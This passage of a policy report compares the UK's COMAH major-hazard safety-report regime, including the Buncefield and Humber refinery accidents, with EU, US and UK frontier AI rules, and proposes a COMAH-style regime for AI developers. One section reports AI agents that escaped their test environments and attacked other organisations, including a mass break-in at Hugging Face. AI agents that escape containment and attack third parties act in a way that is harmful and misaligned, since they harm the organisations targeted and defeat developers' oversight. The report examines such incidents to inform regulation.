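The authority's own inexperience may also partly explain why some reports were returned. Operators and officials had debated how much detail a report needed, and the authority and the Chemical Industries Association wrote guidance on this. The authority also revised its assessment procedure at the beginning of 2002, after most of the reports had arrived.

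The 30% figure is still good evidence that the examinations were more than a formality. Under the general duty alone, nobody would have asked these operators for a written argument, and the gaps in their reasoning would probably have gone unnoticed. The figure is much weaker evidence about safety, because an operator could correct a report without changing the plant.

### Buncefield

The best-known accident at a COMAH site happened at the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead on 11 December 2005. Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture between Total and Chevron, ran the upper-tier site within the depot where the accident began.

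On the Saturday evening, petrol from a pipeline began filling one of the tanks. At about three in the morning the tank's gauge stuck and kept showing the same level while the petrol rose, so the alarms that relied on it stayed silent. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have cut off the flow, but it did not work. Petrol ran over the top for more than 20 minutes and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at about six o'clock.

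The explosion injured 43 people, and the fire burned for several days. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday and the business park next door was almost empty. Fuel and firefighting foam escaped from the walled enclosures around the tanks and polluted the groundwater. The investigators put the total cost at about £1 billion.

Investigators traced the overflow to two faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months, and nobody had dealt with the cause. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position, but the people who installed and used the switch did not understand this and left the padlock off. In 2010 a court fined five companies, including Total and the depot's operator.

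COMAH's hold point could not have prevented the accident. The depot had opened in 1968, so its operator could keep running it whether or not the authority had finished assessing the depot's safety report.

A close examination of the report might not have prevented it either. Overfilling is an obvious way for a petrol tank to fail, and an assessor would expect a report to cover it. But on paper the tank had two separate defences, a gauge with alarms and an independent switch. To use invented figures, if a faulty gauge would cause an overflow once in five years with nothing else to stop the flow, and the switch fails one time in 100, the operator can expect an overflow once in 500 years. If the switch is out of action, the true figure is once in five years, but the calculation in the report is the same.

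An inspector on the site had a better chance of finding the faults, which no assessor could have seen from an office. She could have asked for the gauge's fault records or asked a technician to show her how the switch worked, and either request might have exposed a fault. But inspections cover only a sample of the equipment, so she might not have asked.

The force of the explosion was a separate problem. Before 2005, operators and regulators generally assumed that the worst credible accident at a petrol depot was a large pool fire, because petrol at ordinary temperatures evaporates much more slowly than leaking LPG. At Buncefield, the petrol broke into droplets as it fell down the side of the tank, which produced far more vapour than expected. An operator could therefore have written a thorough safety report that badly understated the danger to people nearby, and an assessor who shared the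 assumption would have had no reason to object.

Later reviews led to many changes in technical requirements, especially for fuel storage, and in how the authority works, according to Focus on Enforcement's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), the government review of how regulators were applying the regime. CBA (2017), the trade association for chemical distributors, reports that by 2017 the authority's strategic priorities included checking sites against the standards written after Buncefield.

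Reports on this type of accident can now be more specific. *A simple end-to-end guide to COMAH report writing and Management*, by Manton and Eccles, analyses an overflowing tank using guidance that regulators and industry produced together after Buncefield. It lists the equipment that prevents the overflow, such as the gauge and the independent switch, and the jobs that people must do, such as calculating how much room is left in the tank, responding to alarms, and putting the gauge and switch back into service correctly after maintenance. The last of those jobs would cover the missing padlock. An inspector could check each item on site.

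### The Humber refinery

The authority publishes reports on some of its larger investigations. HSE's *Investigation reports* lists Buncefield, a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in 2000, and an explosion at the ConocoPhillips Humber refinery on 16 April 2001.

At the Humber refinery, a bend in a pipe burst and released a cloud of flammable gas, which exploded. Nobody died, partly because it was a bank holiday and few people were on site. The pipe had corroded from the inside, close to a point where the operator injected water to wash out deposits. The operator had added this injection point to the original design without properly assessing what the water would do to the metal downstream, and had never inspected the bend that failed.

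The fault resembles the one at Flixborough, where engineers also altered the pipework without working out the consequences. A safety report would normally describe the operator's procedure for controlling such changes. An assessor can judge whether the procedure is good, but a change that somebody made years earlier without following it will not appear in the report. To find it, someone has to compare the drawings with the plant and ask about the differences.

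Both accidents resulted more from the condition of the plant than from a weak argument in the safety report. That is a reason to put effort into inspection, though two accidents are a small sample. The sample is also biased, because public investigation reports cover faults that caused explosions and leave out those that operators found and repaired while preparing their safety reports.

### What operators said had changed

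HSE tried to find those repairs by asking operators about them. About 120 sites had entered the upper tier for the first time under COMAH, which gave HSE a natural comparison with sites that had been there for years. In the study design Thomas described in 2003, HSE would compare the new entrants with established upper-tier sites and with lower-tier sites, which did not have to write a report. It chose comparison sites close to the threshold where it could, so that they would resemble the new entrants.

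The study had three parts. A contractor, Entec, sent questionnaires to operators and interviewed some of them, keeping their answers anonymous so that they could criticise the regime freely. HSE separately questioned roughly 45 of its inspectors. It also planned to collect records of accidents and enforcement from April 1996 onwards, three years before COMAH began.

HSE's *Safety report regime* gives the results of the operator survey, for which Entec sent questionnaires to 303 sites and carried out 43 interviews. Half the sites replied to the questionnaire, including 66% of the new entrants. About 90% of sites had changed their arrangements for major-accident hazards because of COMAH, and 55% said that without it the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer.

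These figures are encouraging for the regime, but several things weaken them. The first is that operators who had done nothing may have been less inclined to reply. If all 120 new entrants received a questionnaire, as Thomas planned, about 79 of them answered. That leaves roughly 72 replies from the 183 sites in the comparison groups, a response rate of only about 40%.

The survey's questions were also about COMAH as a whole. Every COMAH operator has to write a prevention policy and take all measures necessary, and the survey included lower-tier sites, which have these duties but do not have to write a safety report. A change "as a result of COMAH" could have come from those duties, an inspector's visit or the safety report, and the 90% figure does not distinguish between them.

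A change does not necessarily improve safety, since a new filing system and a new shut-off valve would both count. The 55% figure is more useful than the 90% figure because it takes into account what would have happened without the regulations, but that is still the operator's own guess.

HSE also found that writing a report helped operators to identify systematically where they needed to make changes, but could delay those changes. A manager might, for example, put off an obvious repair until the report had ranked every risk on the site. Britton had tried to avoid a similar problem by encouraging operators to include an improvement plan, so that they could submit the report on time and finish slower work later.

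In a study it had commissioned, HSE concluded that the regime's financial impact on industry had been significant and that the judgement on value for money was "finely balanced".

HSE's *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999* set out to estimate the costs and benefits of the regulations and compare them with officials' predictions. It did not try to explain why some sites performed better than others, so it could not isolate the contribution of the safety report.

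The 2015 regulations require HSE to review after five years whether they have met their objectives. HSE gathered evidence from operators, emergency planners and emergency services with a questionnaire, *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*, designed to take 10 to 15 minutes. A questionnaire this short can reveal which duties people find confusing or expensive, but it can provide very little evidence about whether the duties prevent explosions.

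### Why accident counts do not settle the question

Counting accidents is the obvious way to judge a safety regime. Governments had to report the most serious accidents at COMAH sites to the European Commission. There were four in the year to March 2001, none of which caused serious or fatal injuries, according to Wired-Gov's *Four Major Accidents at Major Hazard Sites in 2000/01* (2003). By 2013 the authority was typically reporting five a year, among about 100 serious incidents of all kinds. It told Focus on Enforcement that these figures had been fairly constant for some time.

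With about 950 sites in the regime, five accidents a year is one per 190 sites each year. At that rate, the 120 new entrants in Thomas's study would have had about three accidents in five years. One accident more or fewer would have looked like a large change but could easily have been due to chance.

The same problem affects the national total. Suppose that safety reports cut the number of major accidents by a fifth, from an average of five a year to four. If accidents happen independently, the random variation in a count is roughly the square root of its expected size. To be reasonably sure that a difference is real, analysts usually want it to be at least twice the random variation. Comparing T years before the change with T years after it, they would need:

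(5 − 4) × T ≥ 2 × √(5T + 4T)

This gives T = 36, so analysts would need 36 years of records on each side, during which nothing else that affects accidents could change. If the reports had halved the number of accidents, about five years on each side would be enough. The steady figures are therefore some evidence against a large effect in the years they cover, but they are compatible with a smaller but still useful one.

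Employment in the chemicals sector fell from 173,000 in 1996 to about 100,000, and foreign companies came to own two thirds of the sites. The authority believed that pressure to cut costs had led operators at some sites to reduce staff and investment, raising the risk of a major accident there. If it was right, a constant number of accidents could mean that the regime was offsetting a growing risk. It could also mean that the regime was making no difference while the industry shrank.

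The regime also has no good comparison group. Every site above the upper threshold has to write a report, and sites below it hold smaller quantities of dangerous substances, so they should have fewer major accidents anyway.

Thomas proposed using more common events as a substitute. HSE already recorded incidents that could have grown into major accidents, such as escapes of flammable substances and electrical short circuits, and he suggested comparing the number per 100 sites in each group. This gives analysts more data, but it depends on operators reporting the incidents. An operator that takes its new safety report seriously may start to notice and report small leaks that it used to ignore, which would make its record look worse even though its site had become safer.

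The offshore regime's effect on safety is also hard to separate from other changes, because the Piper Alpha disaster led both to new regulations and to the industry's own safety efforts. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* concluded that safety cases were having a positive effect on how the industry managed safety, but acknowledged that other factors, including those efforts, had also played a part.

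### Charges, staff and consistency

The 2013 review covered the regime from the operator's side. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Making regulation work* describes the wider government programme it belonged to, a "Red Tape Challenge" in which officials examined more than 21,000 rules. A small team spent a few weeks visiting businesses and reading comments on a website, and its summary deliberately concentrated on problems. The complaints help identify what can go wrong, but they do not measure how common each problem is.

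Operators accepted the need for the regulations and generally thought well of the inspectors. Their main complaint was the charges. The authority recovered about £3.5 million from some 200 chemical companies in 2011/12, an average of £17,500 each. Across all COMAH sites, the average charge for inspections alone was £7,500. Some bills were far larger, and one company reported that its yearly charge had risen from an average of £20,000 to £120,000.

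These sums are small compared with the cost of a disaster. If all 950 sites paid the average inspection charge, the total would be about £7 million a year. Preventing one accident as costly as Buncefield every 140 years would cover that. But most of the regime's cost comes from the operators' own time, their consultants' fees and the safety measures themselves. Beale (2004), in *Evaluating the Impact of the COMAH Regime on Chemical Manufacturing Sites*, wrote that his company, Ciba, had devoted significant resources to preparing and maintaining the documents for its two upper-tier sites.

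Some operators also said that hourly charging had made them reluctant to ask inspectors for advice, because the authority might charge for the answer and then inspect the site to follow up. Some companies had reportedly postponed improvements because of the charges. These effects matter more than the money, because a regime like this depends on operators being frank about their weaknesses, and charges can discourage that.

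The authority had trouble finding enough specialists, though by 2013 it had recently filled some long-standing vacancies in fields such as mechanical engineering. The Environment Agency had assigned COMAH work to fewer inspectors so that each could spend more of their time on it and gain experience. One operator noted that inspectors could not make all their planned visits because they also had to respond to incidents. Others complained that their inspector changed every couple of years and that they had to pay for the new one to read the file.

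A shortage of inspectors reduces the scrutiny a running site receives without interrupting production, and few people outside the site will notice. The shortage at the Building Safety Regulator was much more visible because developers could not start work without a decision.

Operators also found inspectors inconsistent. One said inspectors had reached completely different conclusions after looking at the same thing, and a trade body passed on reports that inspectors required different things at company sites in different parts of the country. The authority replied that sites that look alike can differ in ways that matter, such as the geology beneath them. That is probably true of some cases, but goal-setting law depends on individual judgement, and two competent engineers will sometimes disagree about what is reasonably practicable. Few companies appealed, because they feared damaging the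 relationship with their inspector and knew that a longer dispute could mean a larger bill.

### Whether safety reports become paperwork

A more basic criticism is that people write safety cases to confirm what they already believe. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers.

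Manton and Eccles quote the review at length as a warning to COMAH operators. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft gave the project to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed them off when it should not have. The team also classed the risk of a catastrophic fire near a hot air duct as tolerable. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and said that the team had "outsourced its thinking". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a matter of documenting its safety.

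Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this is a general weakness of the method. Engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is safe and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Her remedy is to make engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

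COMAH reports have shown some of the same symptoms. Beals wrote in 2004 that few safety reports were truly part of how operators managed safety, and that many operators saw them mainly as a "hurdle". In 2013, some operators told Focus on Enforcement that the report could become an end in itself and take time away from other safety work. One said the report took a great deal of effort and did not improve the company's existing systems.

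The documents can also become too long to use. Manton and Eccles write that the report for a simple terminal with a few tanks can reach 400 pages, and that a refinery's may fill many volumes. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle (2019) explain in *Joining up the dots* that reports grow because operators often add a new part when the regulations or the assessment criteria change, instead of rewriting the old ones. The same information then appears in several places, and someone who updates one may forget the others. All four authors are consultants who sell help with these problems, so they have a reason to emphasise them, but their description fits what the regulator and the operators said.

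The authority replies that the main benefit comes from preparing the report, because this makes the operator think through its hazards systematically. Britton made this argument in 2003, while conceding that the exercise could become expensive and have little to do with the daily running of the site. His best evidence was an improvement plan from a steelworks that handled carbide, which gives off an explosive gas when it gets wet. While preparing its report, the company noticed that railway wagons were bringing in snow and ice, which melted into puddles in the unloading hall. It also found that the ground around the unloading bay sloped so that water could collect there, and that workers had to unload lorries outdoors in the rain. It planned to rebuild the slope and began looking into ways to clear the wagons and unload lorries indoors.

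This required only a simple, systematic check of where water could meet carbide, and the duty to write a report gave the company a reason to do it. It is only one example, chosen by an official who wanted to encourage such plans, but it shows a plausible way for paperwork to make a site safer. HSE's survey is consistent with this, since more than half of the operators that replied credited COMAH with changes they would otherwise have made much later or not at all.

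COMAH also partly answers Leveson's criticism. Britton wanted operators to ask what more they could do and why they were not doing it, which requires them to look for what is missing. If the operator avoids these questions, an outside assessor with no stake in the plant's reputation can press them. But the assessor starts from the operator's account of the site, so she can find a weak argument more easily than an accident the operator never thought of.

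The other part of the reply is to check the report against the site. By 2013 the authority had shifted effort from assessing reports in the office to visiting sites. Operators welcomed the change, and the accidents at Buncefield and the Humber refinery support it, because faults in the equipment caused both.

The argument about preparation depends heavily on who prepares the report. If a consultant writes it and the operator files it, the consultant does most of the thinking and then leaves. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who run the system. Manton and Eccles apply this to COMAH by suggesting that the manager of each unit on a site own the part of the report that covers it, and that the unit's process engineer update that part whenever the plant changes. An engineer who had to keep the page on tank overflows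 up to date would have good reason to ask why the gauge kept sticking.

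## How current AI laws and commitments compare with COMAH

COMAH's rules for a new upper-tier site have five parts that a lawmaker could copy: a required report, a duty on the authority to examine it, a duty to reply, a hold point and a power to stop. The table compares these parts with the main laws, bills and commitments for frontier AI in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

| | Required report | Duty on a regulator to examine it | Duty to reply | Hold point | Power to stop |
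| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMAH, new upper-tier site | Safety report | Yes | Yes | Until the conclusions arrive | Yes, and compulsory for serious deficiency |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model Report, for developers that sign the Code | No | No | No, the developer only has to file | Yes, but optional |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and a report on each new model | Only for incident reports | No | No, the developer only has to publish | No, only fines |
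| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | No | No | No | No, only fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No, an auditor does the checking | No | No | No |
| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | Only if the developer wants a certificate | No, a private body would do it | No | No | No, but the developer could lose its certificate |
| White House accord | None that the law enforces | No | No | No | No |
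| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No | No | No | No |

None of the AI laws or commitments makes a developer wait for a regulator's response before releasing a model. Some require the developer to file or publish a document by the release date, but it can do so without anyone else having read the document. The EU comes closest to COMAH because it combines a detailed report with a regulator that can take a model off the market.

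### Which models the EU regime covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Like COMAH's tonnage thresholds, this threshold depends on a quantity that is easy to count, not on how careful the company is.

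A developer can usually work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). For an invented model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) = 1.08 × 10²⁵

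The developer chooses both numbers before training starts. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can therefore learn of a model months before it goes on sale. COMAH's pre-construction report also arrives early, but it contains a safety argument, whereas the EU notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold.

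The developer can argue in its notification that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if it is not good enough. This is stricter than anything the COMAH authority can do with a weak safety report, but the decision only affects which rules apply to the model. The Commission has no similar duty to reject a weak argument that a model is safe to release.

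Once a model is in the class, the developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drawn up for the Commission, requires its signatories to send a safety argument without being asked. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

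The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. The Framework sets out the developer's general approach to managing systemic risk. The Model Report covers one model and is the closest thing in AI law to a COMAH safety report. It must describe the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also give the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

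Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer might support this with a trial in which novices who used the model planned the work no better than novices who used a search engine. It might add that the claim would no longer hold if the model gained access to specialist laboratory software. The AI Office would then know which later change to watch for.

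The developer sends its documents at these stages.

| Stage | What the developer owes under the Act or the Code |
| --- | --- |
| It learns that the model will cross the threshold | A notification within two weeks |
| Within four weeks of the notification | A finished Framework, which the AI Office must be able to read within five working days |
| Release in the EU | The Model Report |
| Up to 15 working days after release | The full Model Report, if the AI Office has allowed a delay and has already received an interim version |
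| Every six months, for the developer's most capable models | An updated Model Report, with some exceptions |

The law firm BCLP summarises the rule as requiring a report before the developer places the model on the market. This is normally true, but the permitted delay means the developer can submit the full report three weeks after the public has started using the model. Under COMAH, the operator of a new site must submit its report early enough for the authority to finish examining it before operation starts.

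The update rules are tighter than COMAH's five-yearly review, which is appropriate for products that change several times a year. A developer must also update the report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If a planned change to the model requires an update, the developer must finish the update before making the change available.

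The Code contains one condition that resembles a hold point. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer makes that determination itself, so a company that wrongly believes the risks are acceptable will still meet the condition.

### What happens after the developer files

The AI Act does not require the AI Office to examine a Model Report or reply to it. The Office can do both, and a sensible official would read the report on a powerful new model quickly. But the developer can release the model even if the Office has not had time to read the report, whereas under COMAH a delay in the authority's review also delays a new site.

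Suppose an official reads the report on the invented model and notices that the novices had only two hours to learn to use it. She suspects that a patient user would get much more help from the model. Under COMAH's rules, the regulator would have to send her doubts to the developer in writing before release, although the developer could still release the model. In the EU, the model would probably already be on sale, and the developer might never learn of her doubts.

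Requiring regulators to reply also protects the developer, because a company that hears nothing from EU officials cannot tell whether they found its argument convincing or never read it.

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The staff can get help from a panel of independent scientists, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree. An alert can prompt an investigation but does not oblige the Office to open one.

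### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It may use this power to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluation of the invented model could repeat the novice trial with more time for practice, which would test the developer's claim better than rereading its documents would.

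A regulation that came into force on 10 August adds procedural detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers give access, how the Commission selects experts, and how a developer can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, although a court would probably expect good evidence before upholding this more drastic step.

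A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This may still be too low to stop a determined company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million, which is about 18 days' income from a model that earns €1 billion a month. Under COMAH, by contrast, defying a prohibition notice can lead to prison.

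The bigger difference from COMAH is that the Commission never has to use its power, whereas the COMAH authority must act when a site is seriously deficient. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That was her opinion of what the company should do.

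Article 93 also gives the AI Office the gentler option of starting a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A binding commitment would be much like a condition on a nuclear site licence, except that the developer has to volunteer it.

A late intervention may not undo the harm. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model after a recall. For such a model, the lack of a hold point before release matters more than how strong the regulator's powers are after release.

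### The first uses of those powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

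The requests soon covered a more urgent subject, attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. During tests that summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

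The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

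The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, described the panel's contribution to these questions. By early December, the Commission had not announced any withdrawal, restriction or fine under its new powers, or any evaluation of a model under Article 92. It had held those powers for only four months, which is too short to conclude that it is reluctant to use them. A COMAH authority would also start by asking questions, but it would have a duty to investigate a serious accident.

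After the incidents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this a broad interpretation that could lead to legal disputes with the companies.

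Even if the courts accept it, the Act would apply only after the escape. COMAH applies once a site holds enough of a dangerous substance, but the EU's rules apply mainly once a company offers a model for sale. A developer can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before its Model Report is due.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier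 model, including a summary of their risk assessment, by the time they release it.

SB 53 deals with internal deployment more directly than the EU Act does. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, covers some internal deployment where a model might get around human oversight.

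The Office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but it has no duty to review or reply to the frameworks or the summaries of internal risk. Anyone can read the published documents, so a university researcher may find a weak argument before an official does, but the researcher cannot make the company respond.

In California, a developer that breaks the promises in its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The offshore regulations similarly bind an operator to its accepted safety case. But the developer can weaken its framework without a regulator's agreement, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

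New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to monitor frontier AI developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under this general duty, developers would have judged the risk themselves before release, and the state could have sued them afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

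Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company does what it promises in its documents, much as a COMAH inspector compares a site with its safety report. An audit could reveal that staff had described an evaluation but never run it. But a yearly audit could come months after a model's release.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain some protection if someone sued it for harm its model had caused, so developers would have a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. A developer that was refused a certificate could still release its model.

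### The White House accord and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor would examine the company's controls, and the board could tell its managers to stop. The accord would place neither under a legal duty to do so, and no court could enforce it.

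The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models by agreement with their developers, but it has no power to make developers submit models or to block a release.

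### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies safety cases to training, an earlier stage than the release that triggers the EU's Model Report. Training is a sensible place to start, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test rather than a product on sale. A safety case for training could set out how the developer isolates its agents and what would happen if one layer of isolation failed.

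A company can write a safety case for itself, but its own staff then examine it and its own managers decide whether to go ahead. An outside examiner would need a legal right to see the safety case and a separate legal power to refuse permission. Reuters reported that, in the same month, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Congress would have to decide whether the regulator could refuse permission or only receive the documents.

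Anthropic had proposed more detailed rules in June, when its chief executive published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one, as they could under a scheme like SB 813. A qualified outsider would therefore see the documents, but none of these duties is a hold point.

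In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it.

Embedded evaluators could catch faults that COMAH's office assessments and occasional inspections can miss, like the padlock at Buncefield. An evaluator who works beside the engineers every day is much more likely to notice that a supposedly isolated test is connected to the internet. But she may also come to share the engineers' assumptions, or hesitate to criticise people she works with.

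Unless a contract or a law lets her halt the work, the company's managers can listen to her objection and carry on. A COMAH inspector, by contrast, can stop a dangerous plant from operating even if its managers disagree.

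## How a COMAH-type regime for AI developers would work

An AI version of COMAH would need a rule about whom it covers, a report, a regulator who must examine the report and reply, hold points, and a power to stop the regulated activity. Researchers have proposed some of these parts for AI, but the combination described here is this report's own, and lawmakers could choose differently on many points.

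### What would replace tonnage

COMAH applies to a site based on the quantity of dangerous substances it holds, which an inspector can check against a stock list. The closest AI equivalent is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. A high threshold also exempts small companies. Caputo (2025) adds that officials can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources those companies need.

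But Caputo also reports growing evidence that the era of ever larger initial training runs is ending. Developers can instead use more inference compute, the computing that runs a trained model, by letting the model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that requires 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or tries many answers. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the EU and California thresholds, even if it could do the same damage.

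COMAH sets a much lower threshold for flammable liquids that a site keeps above their boiling point. An AI law could likewise set a lower training threshold for models that run with a lot of inference compute. This would be harder to enforce than the COMAH rule, since a developer can increase a model's inference compute without building anything.

Training compute is also harder to measure than tonnes of a dangerous substance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count work that it repeats after a failed run, or the compute it uses to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a run needs 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations, but it crashes and the developer has to repeat a tenth of the work. The total is 1.045 × 10²⁶, so the model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the repeated work counts.

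A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. This would measure the hazard more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, because a company that never tests never learns that its model has passed the threshold. Officials also cannot add capabilities together as they add tonnes. Two half-full LPG tanks hold as much gas as one full tank, but two models that can each do half the work of designing a virus may or may not be able to do all of it together.

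Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the size of the developer. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can check this figure, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. But spending doesn't measure hazard. COMAH applies regardless of company size, so even a tiny firm with two kilograms of dioxin needs a safety report. A spending threshold would miss a small AI company that had an unusually efficient training method, or one that trained a published model to do something more harmful.

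*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also discusses a possible threshold based on impact, such as the number of commercial users. Counting commercial users would miss any model that a developer keeps for its own use.

The regime would probably work best if it covered companies that spent heavily or did very large training runs, and required them to test all their leading models for dangerous capabilities. The test results would determine which models had to wait at a hold point. A developer could not escape the regime by refusing to test, although it could still test half-heartedly.

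### The company, the model or the training run

British regulators faced a version of this choice when COMAH replaced CIMAH's separate reports on each installation with one report on the whole site.

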